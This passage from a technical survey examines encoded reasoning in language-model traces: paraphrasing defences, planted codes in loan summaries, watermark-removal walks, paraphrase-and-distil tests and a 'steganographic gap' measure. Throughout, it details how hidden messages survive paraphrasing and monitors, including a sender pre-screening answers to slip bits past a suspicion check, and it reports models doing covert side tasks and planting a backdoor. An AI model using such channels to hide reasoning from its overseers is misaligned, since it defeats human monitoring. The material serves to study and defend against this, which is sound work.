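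| What the rewriter does | Connectives (bits) | Order of steps (bits) | Test case (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| Redraws half the connectives at random | 1.9 | 1 | 2 | 4.9 |
| Redraws all the connectives | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Also puts the steps in a standard order | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the second row, a redrawn connective comes out the same half the time, so the receiver sees the wrong word 25% of the time. The capacity of each choice falls to

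$$1+0.25\log_2 0.25+0.75\log_2 0.75\approx 0.19\text{ bits}.$$

A sender can compensate for such partial rewriting by writing more. A thousand connectives could still carry up to 189 bits if an error-correcting code spread each bit over many words. To erase the last two bits in the table, the rewriter would have to pick its own test case and redo the arithmetic, and so do part of the reasoning itself.

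The paraphrase also has to happen before the hidden message is read. If a developer paraphrases a finished trace, the model has already used the original wording to reach its answer, and the paraphrase affects only later readers, such as another agent. To disrupt hidden reasoning, the developer has to interrupt the model, replace what it has written and let it continue from the replacement. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) proposes doing this at several points in a long trace. This would not stop the model from hiding a value and using it between two interruptions.

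### An early measurement

Roger and Greenblatt measured how many hidden bits survive a paraphrase. They thought the models of the time were probably not hiding their reasoning, so they built the strongest hiding schemes they could and tested paraphrasing against those. In each test, a program hid a random string of bits in a language model's answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the answer, and another program tried to recover the string. They tested six kinds of scheme on 256 open-ended instructions and 254 mathematics questions. Two of the schemes adapted existing watermarks, and the other four relied on a model instructed to convey the string through some feature of its answer.

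They counted how often the whole message arrived intact. If a fraction $f$ of $n$-bit messages arrive intact and the rest arrive as pure noise, the payload per answer is

$$C=n-f\log_2\frac1f-(1-f)\log_2\frac{2^n-1}{1-f},$$

which is roughly $fn$ for long messages.

Before paraphrasing, some schemes hid several bits per answer without noticeably harming its quality. After it, the payload was almost always below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the schemes that damaged the answers most conveyed more than 1 bit per answer. For comparison, answers from Llama 2, one of the models in the study, had an average entropy of 783 bits on the open-ended instructions and 521 bits on the mathematics questions.

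Roger and Greenblatt concluded that a limit of 3 bits per kilobyte would make encoded reasoning mostly useless. That limit is less reassuring for a long trace, because ten thousand tokens of English take up about 40 kilobytes. This would leave room for 120 bits, enough to record the ball's position in the five-cup task about 50 times. The average can also be low even if some messages arrive complete. If a 30-bit message arrives intact in one answer out of 15, the average is about 2 bits per answer, but that may be enough for a sender who needs to succeed only once.

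Long messages also help a sender against a paraphraser that is good at spotting them. If the receiver and the paraphraser each notice the message with probability $q$, independently, the payload is about $nq(1-q)$. With $n=30$ and $q=0.9$, the paraphraser misses only one message in ten, but an average of 2.7 bits per answer get through. Roger and Greenblatt found that a second model could screen out the most blatant schemes by scoring how suspicious each answer looked. But when the sender ran the same check first and sent a harmless answer whenever the original failed, one scheme still got an average of 2 bits past the paraphraser.

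Paraphrasing reduced quality scores on the open-ended instructions by 8% but had little effect on the mathematics questions, where GPT-3.5's paraphrases of GPT-4's answers kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5's own answers. However, a GPT-4 judge based the scores on how good the reasoning looked, regardless of whether the final answer was correct.

The paraphraser was deliberately a weaker model, because a developer can trust a paraphraser only if it is too weak to read the hidden message and pass it on. But this weakness also limits what it can rewrite. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a model picking a large prime number for a cryptographic program. A weak paraphraser might realise that the choice could carry a message but be unable to find another prime. In computer code, it may not know whether it can safely swap two function calls whose order might encode a bit.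 Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising models for text that is hard to paraphrase, such as an obscure example where a standard one would do.

### Six planted channels

Anwar and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing removes messages carried by meaning as well as by wording and layout. In their experiment, a model first summarises a loan application and then decides from the summary alone whether to accept it. The correct decision always depends on whether the applicant is English or Welsh, but the summary must not mention nationality. Income and expenses predict the correct decision only about 70% of the time, so to do better, the model has to hide the applicant's nationality, a one-bit payload, in the summary.

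The researchers planted this bit in six ways, two for each of three types of channel. Structural channels use the layout of the text, syntactic channels use its words and grammar, and semantic channels use its meaning. For each channel, they trained a copy of the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B on summaries that already carried the code, teaching it to write such summaries and, as a separate task, to make decisions from them. Every copy decided correctly 100% of the time when it read the original summaries.

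The original Qwen model then paraphrased 1,000 new summaries per channel under each of two sets of instructions. The mild instructions were to standardise the wording but keep the structure and every detail. They were adapted from a test Anthropic uses to look for encoded reasoning. The strong instructions were to assume that any feature of the text's form might hide a message, and to replace all such features while preserving the meaning. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions after paraphrasing, averaged over three training runs. Guessing would give 50%.

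| What carried the bit | Type | After mild rewriting | After strong rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in headings | Structural | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or bulleted list | Structural | 96% | 74% |
| Choice between two near-synonyms | Syntactic | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | Syntactic | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or sceptical memo | Semantic | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | Semantic | 100% | 100% |

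The mild rewriter fully removed only the code that used the choice between active and passive sentences. As expected, it left the heading code untouched, because it was instructed to keep the structure. The strong rewriter did much better against codes in layout and wording, but barely affected the semantic channels. For the summaries that interpreted the same facts favourably or unfavourably, 83% of the two-word sequences in its paraphrases were new, yet the model still decoded every paraphrase.

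A score between 50% and 100% can leave a usable channel. If the errors are independent, a sender can repeat the same bit in 25 summaries, and a receiver who takes a majority vote will raise 74% accuracy to more than 99%. A score below 50% also leaves information, because a receiver who reversed every guess would turn the 38% for near-synonyms into 62%. A likely explanation for the 38% is that a paraphraser told to choose different words often swaps one synonym for the other, which inverts the code instead of erasing it.

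These scores also come from receivers that learned the code before any paraphrasing and could not adjust to the paraphrased messages. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, found that paraphrasing disrupted a code two AI agents had already developed, but three pairs of agents still learned to communicate when a paraphraser rewrote every message from the start.

Strong rewriting also damaged the content. The Qwen model compared 100 originals per channel with their paraphrases and rated the content as degraded in 16% of the strong rewriter's cases overall and 24% for the near-synonym channel, compared with about 3% for the mild rewriter. The strong rewriter changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly ones in one case and 12 years to "a decade and a half" in another.

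The same model wrote the paraphrases and judged them, so it may have overlooked some of its own errors. But Anwar and colleagues confirmed in another test that the damage affected decisions. They gave 2,000 summaries with no code in them to a model that had learned to decide from ordinary summaries. Strong rewriting reduced the model's overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%, but its accuracy on applications it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59%. Vaguer wording had removed some of the bad news, such as high expenses, that would have justified a rejection.

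The codes in this experiment were artificial. Anwar and colleagues caution that codes a model develops during reinforcement learning may be noisier and easier to disrupt than ones it copies from clean examples, so their results show only that paraphrasing can fail. Each code also used a single known feature, but a real one might combine several, which could make it harder to remove.

The loan data were synthetic, and a loan summary allows unusual freedom in what to mention and how to present it. A mathematical trace allows less, but the choice of which approach to try first could still carry a message. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that meaning-based channels in mathematical and scientific reasoning also survived ordinary paraphrasing. In the scientific tasks, telling the paraphraser which kind of reasoning carried the message greatly reduced the channel.

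A rewriter with access to the loan application might have stopped one of the two semantic channels. The sceptical memos discussed matters that were not in the application, such as credit history and collateral, and the rewriter could have checked for these and deleted them. The other channel, which interpreted true facts favourably or unfavourably, would be harder to stop because the rewriter would need its own opinion of what the facts implied.

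### Training a paraphraser to expose hidden content

A paraphraser could translate hidden content into plain language instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained one to do this for a model that tracked coin flips in codewords. They used a second model that did not know the codewords as the outside reader. The paraphraser received more reward when the steganographic gap was smaller. This gap is how much more the trace helped the model that knew the code than it helped the outside reader. The paraphraser lost reward if the model that knew the code did worse with the paraphrase than with the original, so it could not succeed by deleting the reasoning.

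The table gives the improvement in accuracy, in percentage points, that each reader gained from the trace.

| Version of the trace | Reader who knows the code | Outside reader |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51 | 3.5 |
| Rewritten by a paraphraser trained only to preserve the first reader's accuracy | 51 | 4.5 |
| Rewritten by a paraphraser trained to close the gap | 51 | 48 |

The outside reader missed 93% of the trace's benefit in the original and only 6% after the gap-closing rewrite. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because translating the codewords adds no information to the trace. The translation lets a reader who does not know the code use the information already there.

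A developer can destroy a hidden message with a paraphraser too weak to decode it, but exposing the message requires one that learns to decode it. A paraphraser that capable could also pass on messages of its own, so the developer has to trust it more.

The method also needs tasks with known answers and a reader that already understands the code. For reasoning traces, the suspected model can be that reader. But a model that recognised the test could deliberately use its own trace poorly, which would reduce the gap that the paraphraser learns from. The codewords in this experiment were conspicuous. Nobody has yet shown that the same training can expose a message in text that reads naturally, or a code that the paraphraser was not trained on.

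### Replacing a text with an equally good one

A paraphrase has to keep the meaning of a text, so it preserves messages carried by that meaning. A warden who only needs text of the same quality can change much more. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) uses this freedom to prove that no watermark can always survive an attacker who keeps the text's quality intact. In the paper's example, a student who wants to remove the watermark from a machine-written essay can use any other essay that would get the same grade.

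The attacker needs one tool that scores how well a text answers the prompt and another that makes small random changes with a reasonable chance of preserving the score. Starting with the watermarked text, the attacker proposes a change, keeps it if the new text scores at least as well as the original, and repeats. This is a random walk through the set of good answers. If small changes can lead from any good answer to any other, and the walk cannot get stuck in a fixed cycle, the text eventually becomes almost independent of the original.

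Suppose the distribution of the final text lies within $\epsilon$ of the walk's long-run distribution, measured by total variation distance. That long-run distribution does not depend on the watermark's secret key. If the watermark detector wrongly flags unmarked text with probability at most $\alpha$, it will pass the final text with probability at least

$$(1-\alpha)(1-\epsilon).$$

The attacker doesn't need to know the key or even which watermarking scheme the model uses.

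The theorem covers watermarks, but the same argument extends to a warden trying to erase a hidden bit. The final text follows almost the same distribution whichever value the bit had. The two distributions are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, so a receiver can guess the bit with an accuracy of at most $\tfrac12+\epsilon$, or 51% if $\epsilon=0.01$. The bound holds even when the text's meaning carries the message. In the loan example, a favourable summary could gradually turn into an unfavourable one if the warden's scoring program rated both equally highly.

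In practice, the tools used to remove a watermark can be much weaker than the model that wrote the text. Zhang and colleagues attacked three watermarks in news articles written by Llama 2, using a small model to replace short stretches of text and other models to score the results. The average detection scores fell from between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above those of unmarked text to between 0.7 and 1.6, too low to count as detection at a 5% false-alarm rate. GPT-4 only slightly preferred the originals to the altered articles. When the small model wrote whole articles alone, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama 2's version in all 40 comparisons, so the scoring step was essential.

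A warden who applied this method to reasoning traces would have to choose the score carefully. If the score measured how often the suspected model reached the right answer after reading the trace, the walk would preserve any hidden reasoning the model relied on, because removing it would lower the score. Having an independent judge score the visible argument would avoid this problem. The sender might also encode a message in the quality of the original text, since the walk accepts only texts that score at least as well. Using the same pass mark for all texts would make that harder.

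The assumption about small changes is also less plausible for reasoning than for news. In a long calculation, changing one step usually invalidates the steps that follow, so the walk may never get from one valid method to another. The warden could propose larger changes, but these would be less likely to be acceptable and would require a more capable rewriter. If a prompt allows only one good answer, the warden cannot change anything, but Zhang and colleagues point out that such an answer cannot carry a watermark either.

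The greatest drawback is that the replacement is no longer the model's own account of its reasoning. This may not matter if the model has to continue from the replacement, since the new text then becomes part of its reasoning. But if the replacement is made after the model has finished, a monitor will see a good argument for the answer that may not be the one the model used.

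## Testing for encoded reasoning by training on paraphrased traces

Developers can also use a paraphraser to look for hidden content. If something in the wording of a trace helps a model reach its answer, changing the wording should make the answers worse. A developer can test this by comparing scores with and without paraphrasing, and doesn't need a sample of innocent reasoning or to know how the content is encoded.

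### Paraphrasing a trace midway

Lanham and colleagues ran an early version of this check in a 2023 study of whether models' written reasoning is faithful. They had a smaller model paraphrase between 20% and 100% of a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning about a question, then checked whether the larger model still reached its answers. They saw no sign of hidden reasoning.

This check uses the model that wrote the trace, so the reader already knows any code the trace contains. But a paraphrase, like a trace with words deleted, is unfamiliar text, and that alone might lower accuracy. Fabien Roger of Anthropic, who had co-written the 2023 study of paraphrasing with Greenblatt, found in exploratory experiments that asking a model to divide its thoughts into labelled blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by 7%. A similar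 drop after paraphrasing would therefore be weak evidence of hidden content.

### The paraphrase-and-distil test

In 2025 Roger published a test that avoids the problem by training models on the paraphrases. It starts with a reasoning model, the teacher, and the base model it was made from. A base model has learned to predict general text but has not yet had reinforcement learning, the stage most likely to teach it a private code. The tester collects traces in which the teacher solved a problem correctly, and a second model paraphrases them. The tester then trains two copies of the base model, the students, to imitate traces, which is called distillation. One student trains on the original traces and the other on the paraphrases, with the final answers included in both cases. Both students then attempt the same problems, each writing its own trace from beginning to end.

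Neither student has to continue from text in an unfamiliar style. If the original wording contained a useful code and the first student learned it, that student should score higher than the second.

Roger took 10,000 correct mathematical traces from an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. He discarded both versions when the paraphrase was more than 25% longer or shorter than the original, which happened about a tenth of the time. The students' scores on MATH differed by only about 1.4 percentage points, and each score had a standard error of about one point.

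Two more students learned to answer without reasoning. One left its trace empty, and the other counted from 1 to 3,000 before answering, which gave it extra forward passes but no useful text. Both did poorly, which showed that the reasoning itself mattered. Reasoning raised scores by more than 50 points, and nearly all of that gain remained when the traces were paraphrased. Roger also trained four weaker base models. They scored far below the Claude 3.7 Sonnet students, but again it made little difference whether they learned from originals or paraphrases.

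### Anthropic's later tests

Anthropic repeated the procedure for Claude Opus 4.6 and described it in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. It gave the paraphraser new instructions because the earlier paraphraser had more often copied large chunks of text unchanged. Two months later, Anthropic ran the test on Claude Mythos Preview with the same paraphraser. The table's scores for Mythos Preview come from *Section 4b*, an online summary of its system card.

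| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| Mathematical traces | 10,000 | 11,000 | 9,000 |
| Paraphraser | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Based on Claude Sonnet 4 | Based on Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Test problems | MATH | AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition | An internal mathematics benchmark |
| Difference between the two students | About 1.4 points | "Very similar" scores | About 0.2 points, both near 86.5% |

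A Mythos Preview student trained on empty traces scored only 16.3%, so reasoning was worth about 70 points.

Both system cards put these results under the heading "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking", but they conclude only that most of the information that a model's traces contain, and that the model uses on mathematical tasks, is "likely human-understandable". The results do not rule out a small code, or a larger one on other tasks. The models solved these problems without tools, whereas much of the concern about hidden reasoning is about agents that use tools and have something to conceal. One participant in the online discussion of Roger's work doubted that a model would have much reason to develop a code for mathematics, except perhaps to save space, and was more interested in settings where a model and its monitor work against each other.

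The number of test answers also limits the precision of the AIME result, however many traces the students were trained on. Each student attempted the 2025 competition's 30 problems 16 times, for a total of 480 answers per student. If both students were right about 80% of the time, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about five points.

Because the test is expensive, Anthropic ran it on traces from checkpoints before the final versions. It expected the same result for the released models because most of the reinforcement learning was already complete and a code would probably emerge gradually. Anthropic tries to keep the content of traces from affecting rewards, but for Opus 4.6 a technical error let it do so in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, mostly late in training. So few episodes are unlikely to have taught the model a code, but testing an earlier checkpoint is a poor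 way to detect any effects they had.

Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview adds that the likely absence of encoded reasoning does not mean the model always writes down what a monitor would need to know. Comparing wordings cannot reveal such omissions. In one Opus 4.6 evaluation, the model had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that could read its trace. Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in its trace 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5.

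Later in 2026, Anthropic's published tests shifted towards chain-of-thought controllability, which is how well a model can control what its trace looks like. The June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 both list tests of controllability, but neither lists a section on encoded content. The June card also lists tests of how much a monitor can learn from the trace. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling its trace and at completing covert side tasks, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that it might be harder to monitor. The results for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon described earlier also concern control.

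These tests are useful, but they do not replace paraphrase-and-distil, because a model might learn a code in training without being able to change its style on request. Paraphrase-and-distil would also be more informative now than when Anthropic first ran it, because Mythos 5's traces are harder to read.

### When the two students score the same

A tester would expect equal scores if the traces contained no useful code, but equal scores can arise in at least two other ways.

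The paraphrase might preserve the code. Anwar and colleagues list this as a weakness of the test, and by planting codes in loan summaries they found that paraphrasers can leave a channel intact. Distillation makes the problem worse, because a student can learn a code that the paraphraser has changed. Suppose a teacher writes a numbered list when the next step calls for an equation and a bulleted list otherwise. If the paraphraser always swaps the two kinds of list, the teacher would misread the result, but a student trained on the paraphrases could learn the reversed code. To break the link between the list and the next step, the paraphraser has to use the same kind of list every time or choose at random. Roger tried both, giving the paraphraser rules for a standard style and sampling its wording randomly.

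When a commenter pressed him on this point, Roger replied with a rough calculation. Let $B$ be the number of points that a code adds to the score, and let $r$ be the share of that benefit that paraphrasing removes. If nothing else affects the students, the difference between their scores is

$$G=rB,\qquad\text{so}\qquad B=\frac{G}{r}.$$

From reading the paraphrases, Roger judged that they must have broken at least 20% of any link between wording and meaning. With $r=0.2$ and $G=1.4$ points, hidden reasoning could account for at most about 7 points, a small part of the 50 or more that the traces added. He said a gap of about 5 points in a future model would worry him a great deal. By the same calculation, hidden reasoning could then account for up to 25 points.

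The weak point is $r$, which Roger estimated by eye. In the loan-summary experiment, the mild rewriter removed only 4 of the 50 points by which the numbered-or-bulleted code beat guessing, or 8%. With $r=0.08$, a gap of 1.4 points would be compatible with a code worth 17.5 points. The same rewriter did not affect the code in the headings, and with $r=0$ the calculation gives no limit. Because $r$ depends so heavily on the code, a tester looking for an unknown code cannot assume that $r$ is high. These figures come from a different model and task, so they do not show that Roger's estimate was wrong.

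Roger also acknowledged that the benefit of reasoning may be spread unevenly through a trace. If a few visible steps account for most of the 50 points, a model might do a lot of hidden thinking in the rest of the trace without much effect on its score.

Equal scores could also mean that the first student never learned the code. The teacher might have developed it over a long course of reinforcement learning, while the student starts from the base model and sees about 10,000 examples. For a well-designed code, the theory of computational security makes this outcome almost certain. Training a student and scoring it is an efficient procedure for examining a set of traces, so it counts as a detector. If the code is computationally secure against anyone who starts with the base model, then for any pass mark,

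$$\big|\Pr[\text{pass}\mid\text{coded traces}]-\Pr[\text{pass}\mid\text{ordinary traces}]\big|\le\text{a negligible amount}.$$

A student trained on the coded originals would therefore do no better than one trained on traces with the same visible reasoning but no code. Anwar and colleagues say the test can detect perfectly secure steganography, but this holds only if the student can read the code. The student might be able to read it if the code was already in the base model, but could not if the key existed only in the weights that reinforcement learning produced.

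Comparing the students' scores with the teacher's helps address this problem. If the teacher relied on a code its students could not learn, it should do clearly better than both of them. When someone suggested that Roger's students had trained too briefly to pick up a code, he replied that the student trained on original traces had come close to the teacher's score, so an unlearned code could not be contributing much. This is a good reply for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the comparisons that Anthropic published for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are only between students. A large gap between teacher and student would be harder to interpret, because months of reinforcement learning may give a teacher skills that a student cannot acquire from a few thousand examples.

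### When the paraphrased student scores lower

A lower score after paraphrasing might mean that the paraphraser erased a code, but the paraphraser might instead have damaged the visible reasoning or produced a style that was harder for the base model to imitate.

Roger's published samples show such damage. In one trace, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly worked out a trigonometric value, then wrote that it would double-check. The paraphrased version instead said the result was wrong, then did the same check. A student trained on such paraphrases learned to do the same. On the same problem, it found the correct sine and cosine, then declared them wrong and gave a false reason. Errors of this kind cannot have lowered accuracy much on MATH, since the overall scores stayed close, but they might matter more on harder problems.

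One of Roger's variations shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. When he had the paraphraser rewrite each trace in separate chunks, the student scored slightly lower than with whole-trace paraphrases. Rewriting in chunks makes the style less consistent, which could disrupt a code more thoroughly but also makes the text harder to learn from. Roger also left paraphrases of unusual length in this set, so part of the difference may come from poorer data.

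Deleting words gave a clearer result. Roger removed words at random from the training traces of one of the weaker models. Removing 5% lowered its score slightly and removing 20% lowered it much more, but the drops were about the same for original and paraphrased traces. If the originals had contained a fragile code that paraphrasing erased, deletion should have lowered the score more with the originals. The similar drops suggest that deletion damaged the ordinary text rather than a hidden code, although Roger considered the experiment ambiguous because base models struggle to imitate badly degraded text.

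Paraphrasing lowers the student's score if it damages the reasoning or erases a code, but it can also raise the score by making untidy reasoning easier to learn from. That gain could offset the loss from erasing a code, and the two students would then score the same.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most useful control is a planted code. A tester would teach a copy of the teacher a known code that raises its score by a known amount, then put its traces through the whole procedure. If the student trained on the original traces outperforms the one trained on paraphrases, the test can detect that code. If it does not, the teacher's accuracy on paraphrased traces would show whether the code survived paraphrasing, and the first student's ability to decode the original traces would show whether it had learned the code. Repeating the experiment with weaker codes would show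 the smallest effect the test can detect and replace Roger's estimate of $r$ with measurements. None of the three published runs reports such a control. Anwar and colleagues did plant codes, but they tested readers that already knew them, so it is still unclear whether a new student would learn them from examples.

To measure the damage paraphrasing does, a tester could paraphrase traces known to contain no code, such as worked solutions written by people, and train students on both versions. Any drop in performance would then come from the paraphrasing itself. The tester could also paraphrase the model's traces a second time. If the first paraphrase had already erased the code, any further drop would have to be damage. This second test works less well if the first paraphrase left part of the code in place or did most of the damage.

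Roger also outlined a way to paraphrase a trace while the model is still writing it, without confusing the model. The tester would divide each trace into chunks, paraphrase a random number of them from the start, and train a student on the mixture. The student would learn to continue from paraphrased text, so a paraphraser could then rewrite each chunk as the student finished it. He noted that the student might still learn a paraphrased version of the code during training. A simpler variant would train the student on chunks in their original wording and introduce the paraphraser only at test time. The student would then be familiar with the format but not with the paraphrased wording, so a fall in accuracy would again have more than one possible cause.

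## Measuring whether a trace helps its author more than an outside reader

Tests that paraphrase a trace are hard to interpret, because the paraphraser can damage the visible reasoning or leave a code in place. Anwar and colleagues propose a test that leaves the trace unchanged. They give the trace to the model that wrote it and to an outside model of similar ability, and measure how much it helps each model with a task. If part of the trace is in a code that only the trace's author can read, the trace should help the author more.

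This test uses evidence that Simmons's warden ignores, namely what the prisoners do after reading the letters. The prisoners hide their messages because they want to escape, so a warden who learns nothing from the letters might still learn something from how the prisoners act.

### Usable information

As the example of counting coin flips showed, Shannon's mutual information is a poor measure of how much a text helps a reader with limited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a lot of information about an opponent's plans, but a reader who cannot break the encryption learns almost nothing from them.

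Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set $\mathcal V$ of prediction methods, those that a particular reader is able to use. A method $f$ reads a text $Z$ and assigns a probability to each possible value of the target $Y$. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any available method can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[Z](Y)\big].$$

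Usable information is the amount by which seeing the text reduces this uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible method, the result equals Shannon's mutual information. For a more limited reader, computation can create usable information. Decrypting a message adds no Shannon information, but it makes an unreadable text usable, as the trained paraphraser did with the coin-flip codewords.

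Anwar and colleagues replace the logarithmic penalty with any score that suits the auditor's purpose, such as accuracy. One reason is that probabilities from different language models are hard to compare, because they are sensitive to differences in style. Let $X$ be the question the auditor sets, $Z$ the trace, $Y$ the correct answer and $u$ the score for a response. The best average score that a reader can achieve is

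$$U_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X,Z)=\sup_{d\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[u(Y,d[X,Z])\big],$$

and the gain from seeing the trace is

$$I_{\mathcal V}=U_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X,Z)-U_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

If answers are scored by accuracy, the gain is the number of percentage points the trace adds to the reader's score. A trace in French gives no gain to a reader who knows only English.

### The steganographic gap

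Anwar and colleagues call the reader who may know the code the receiver. When the suspicion is that a model hides its own reasoning, the receiver is the model that wrote the trace. They call the outside reader the sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's:

$$\Delta=I_{\text{rec}}-I_{\text{sen}}.$$

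Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap,

$$\widetilde\Delta=1-\frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}},$$

which, when positive, is the share of the trace's benefit that the sentinel misses.

Calculating the gap requires four accuracies. The following figures come from an experiment with school mathematics problems. The same model played both roles, but about half the words in the sentinel's copy of each trace were in cipher.

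| | Receiver | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the trace | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Accuracy with the trace | 90.9% | 67.3% |
| Gain (percentage points) | 58.8 | 34.9 |

The gap is 23.9 percentage points. The normalised gap is 23.9/58.8, or 0.41, so the sentinel missed 41% of the benefit.

Both readers had to answer at once, because a reader with time to think could solve the problem without the trace. A trace can also mislead a reader. When every word of the trace was in cipher, the sentinel's accuracy fell to 27.6%, below its score without the trace. The researchers counted this as a gain of zero because, under the definition, a reader can ignore a trace that does not help.

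The method works only if the auditor can replay a trace to both readers, observe their decisions safely and score them against known answers. The hidden content must also affect decisions during the test.

### What the gap has to do with classical detection

Suppose the auditor's task is detection itself. A reader receives a text that is equally likely to be ordinary or to contain a hidden message, and has to decide which it is. Without seeing the text, either reader is right half the time. Anwar and colleagues assume that the receiver always recognises a hidden message, which gives it a gain of ½. They give the sentinel unlimited computing power and knowledge of both distributions, but no key. Its best accuracy is then the familiar $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, where TV is the total variation distance, so its gain is $\mathrm{TV}/2$. The normalised gap is therefore

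$$\widetilde\Delta=1-\frac{\mathrm{TV}/2}{1/2}=1-\mathrm{TV}.$$

A perfectly secure scheme has a gap of 1, and a scheme that the sentinel can always detect has a gap of 0. By Pinsker's inequality, an $\varepsilon$-secure scheme has a gap of at least $1-\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, which is 0.9 when $\varepsilon=0.02$.

The assumption about the receiver is strong, because it fails for the earlier scheme that hides two encrypted bits in a choice among four equally likely words. In that scheme, every ordinary word also decrypts to some two-bit message, so a receiver with the key could not tell whether the sender had hidden one. The result applies only if hidden messages contain a recognisable pattern or the receiver has another way of knowing when to expect a message.

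The same trace can have very different gaps on different tasks. A trace full of strange codewords is easy to spot, so its gap on the detection task is close to 0. If the readers instead have to answer a question from it, the gap may be close to 1, because the sentinel doesn't know what the codewords mean. A large gap on the question-answering task therefore doesn't show that the text looks innocuous.

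Conversely, a message that is perfectly secure against detection from the text alone can produce a large gap once someone uses it. Suppose the writer knows the answer to a four-option multiple-choice question and hides it by choosing one of the four equally likely words. Neither reader can answer the question unaided. All four words remain equally common whichever option is correct, so the sentinel's accuracy stays at 25%. The receiver decrypts the word and answers correctly every time, so the gap is 75 percentage points.

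The auditor doesn't need to know the code to see this gap, but does need a receiver that has the key. If the key is in a model's weights, the auditor can run the model. But if a dishonest operator keeps the key on another machine, running the model will show no gap.

The gap's size also depends little on the message's length. One hidden bit can produce a large gap if it determines an important decision, while a long message that affects no decision produces none. In classical steganalysis, by contrast, shorter messages are generally harder to detect.

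### Experiments with known codes

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on simulated codes because they considered existing models' steganographic abilities rudimentary. In the first experiment, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote ordinary reasoning. The researchers then encoded a random share of the words with a simple letter-substitution cipher, but only in the sentinel's copy. The table shows the normalised gap when the same model served as receiver and sentinel.

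| Share of words in cipher | Coin flips | School mathematics | Harder questions, mostly mathematics and science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gap grew steadily as less of the trace remained legible. But the researchers themselves created the difference between the readers, so the experiment shows only that the measure responds to a difference they already knew about. Because results also varied between tasks, a gap of 0.5 does not correspond to any fixed amount of hidden text.

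The second experiment compared small Qwen models that had learned the coin-flip task through reinforcement learning. One model wrote in plain language, another used two codewords, and a third used those two plus two more. When the four-codeword model was the receiver, the normalised gap was 0.92 with the plain-language model as sentinel, 0.29 with the two-codeword model, and about 0 with an identical copy of the receiver.

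The gap was 0.70 when the two-codeword model was the receiver and the plain-language model was the sentinel. The sentinel lacked two codewords, as it also did when the gap was 0.29. The auditor therefore has to measure what a sentinel can understand rather than infer it from the number of codewords the sentinel lacks.

The third experiment used the version of GPT-4.1 that wrote its reasoning in a cipher. The model planted a backdoor in a computer program, and the readers had to find the secret input that triggered it. After 5,000 training examples, the trained model found the input in 87% of traces and GPT-5 in 30%, a normalised gap of 0.65. After 6,000 examples, GPT-5 found none and the normalised gap reached its maximum of 1, but the trained model found only 24%. The absolute gap had shrunk from 56 to 24 percentage points. A normalised gap can therefore make a code look highly effective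 even when the receiver can seldom use it.

GPT-5 often returned an empty response to the cipher, even when the prompt described the task as decoding, so its guardrails may explain its failures. An auditor who looked only at the scores would mistake a refusal for an inability to understand the text.

A sentinel can also do better when it reasons for longer. The researchers made sentinels keep reasoning about traces from the two-codeword model by repeatedly appending the word "Wait". The gap shrank as the token limit rose. The sentinels could have narrowed it by solving the coin-flip puzzle themselves, although they were instructed not to. But they also stated the codewords' meanings more often, which suggests that at least part of the improvement came from decoding.

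### Public cues and planted channels

As a control, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to use a cue any reader could understand. In another version of the loan task, the model summarised applications in a positive tone for Welsh applicants and a negative tone for English ones. Both the trained model and its untrained base model decided correctly about 88% of the time after reading the summaries. The base model had started from a lower score, so it gained more from the summaries, and the normalised gap was −1.

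When the task was to name the applicant's nationality, neither model could extract it from the summary, and the gap was zero. The researchers conclude that the tone is a public code and so is not steganographic by their definition. That conclusion fits the definition, but neither result would alert an auditor checking whether nationality had influenced the decision. In the earlier experiment by Farquhar and colleagues that inspired this one, a model also began with a public code but moved to a private one after much more training, and a gap then appeared.

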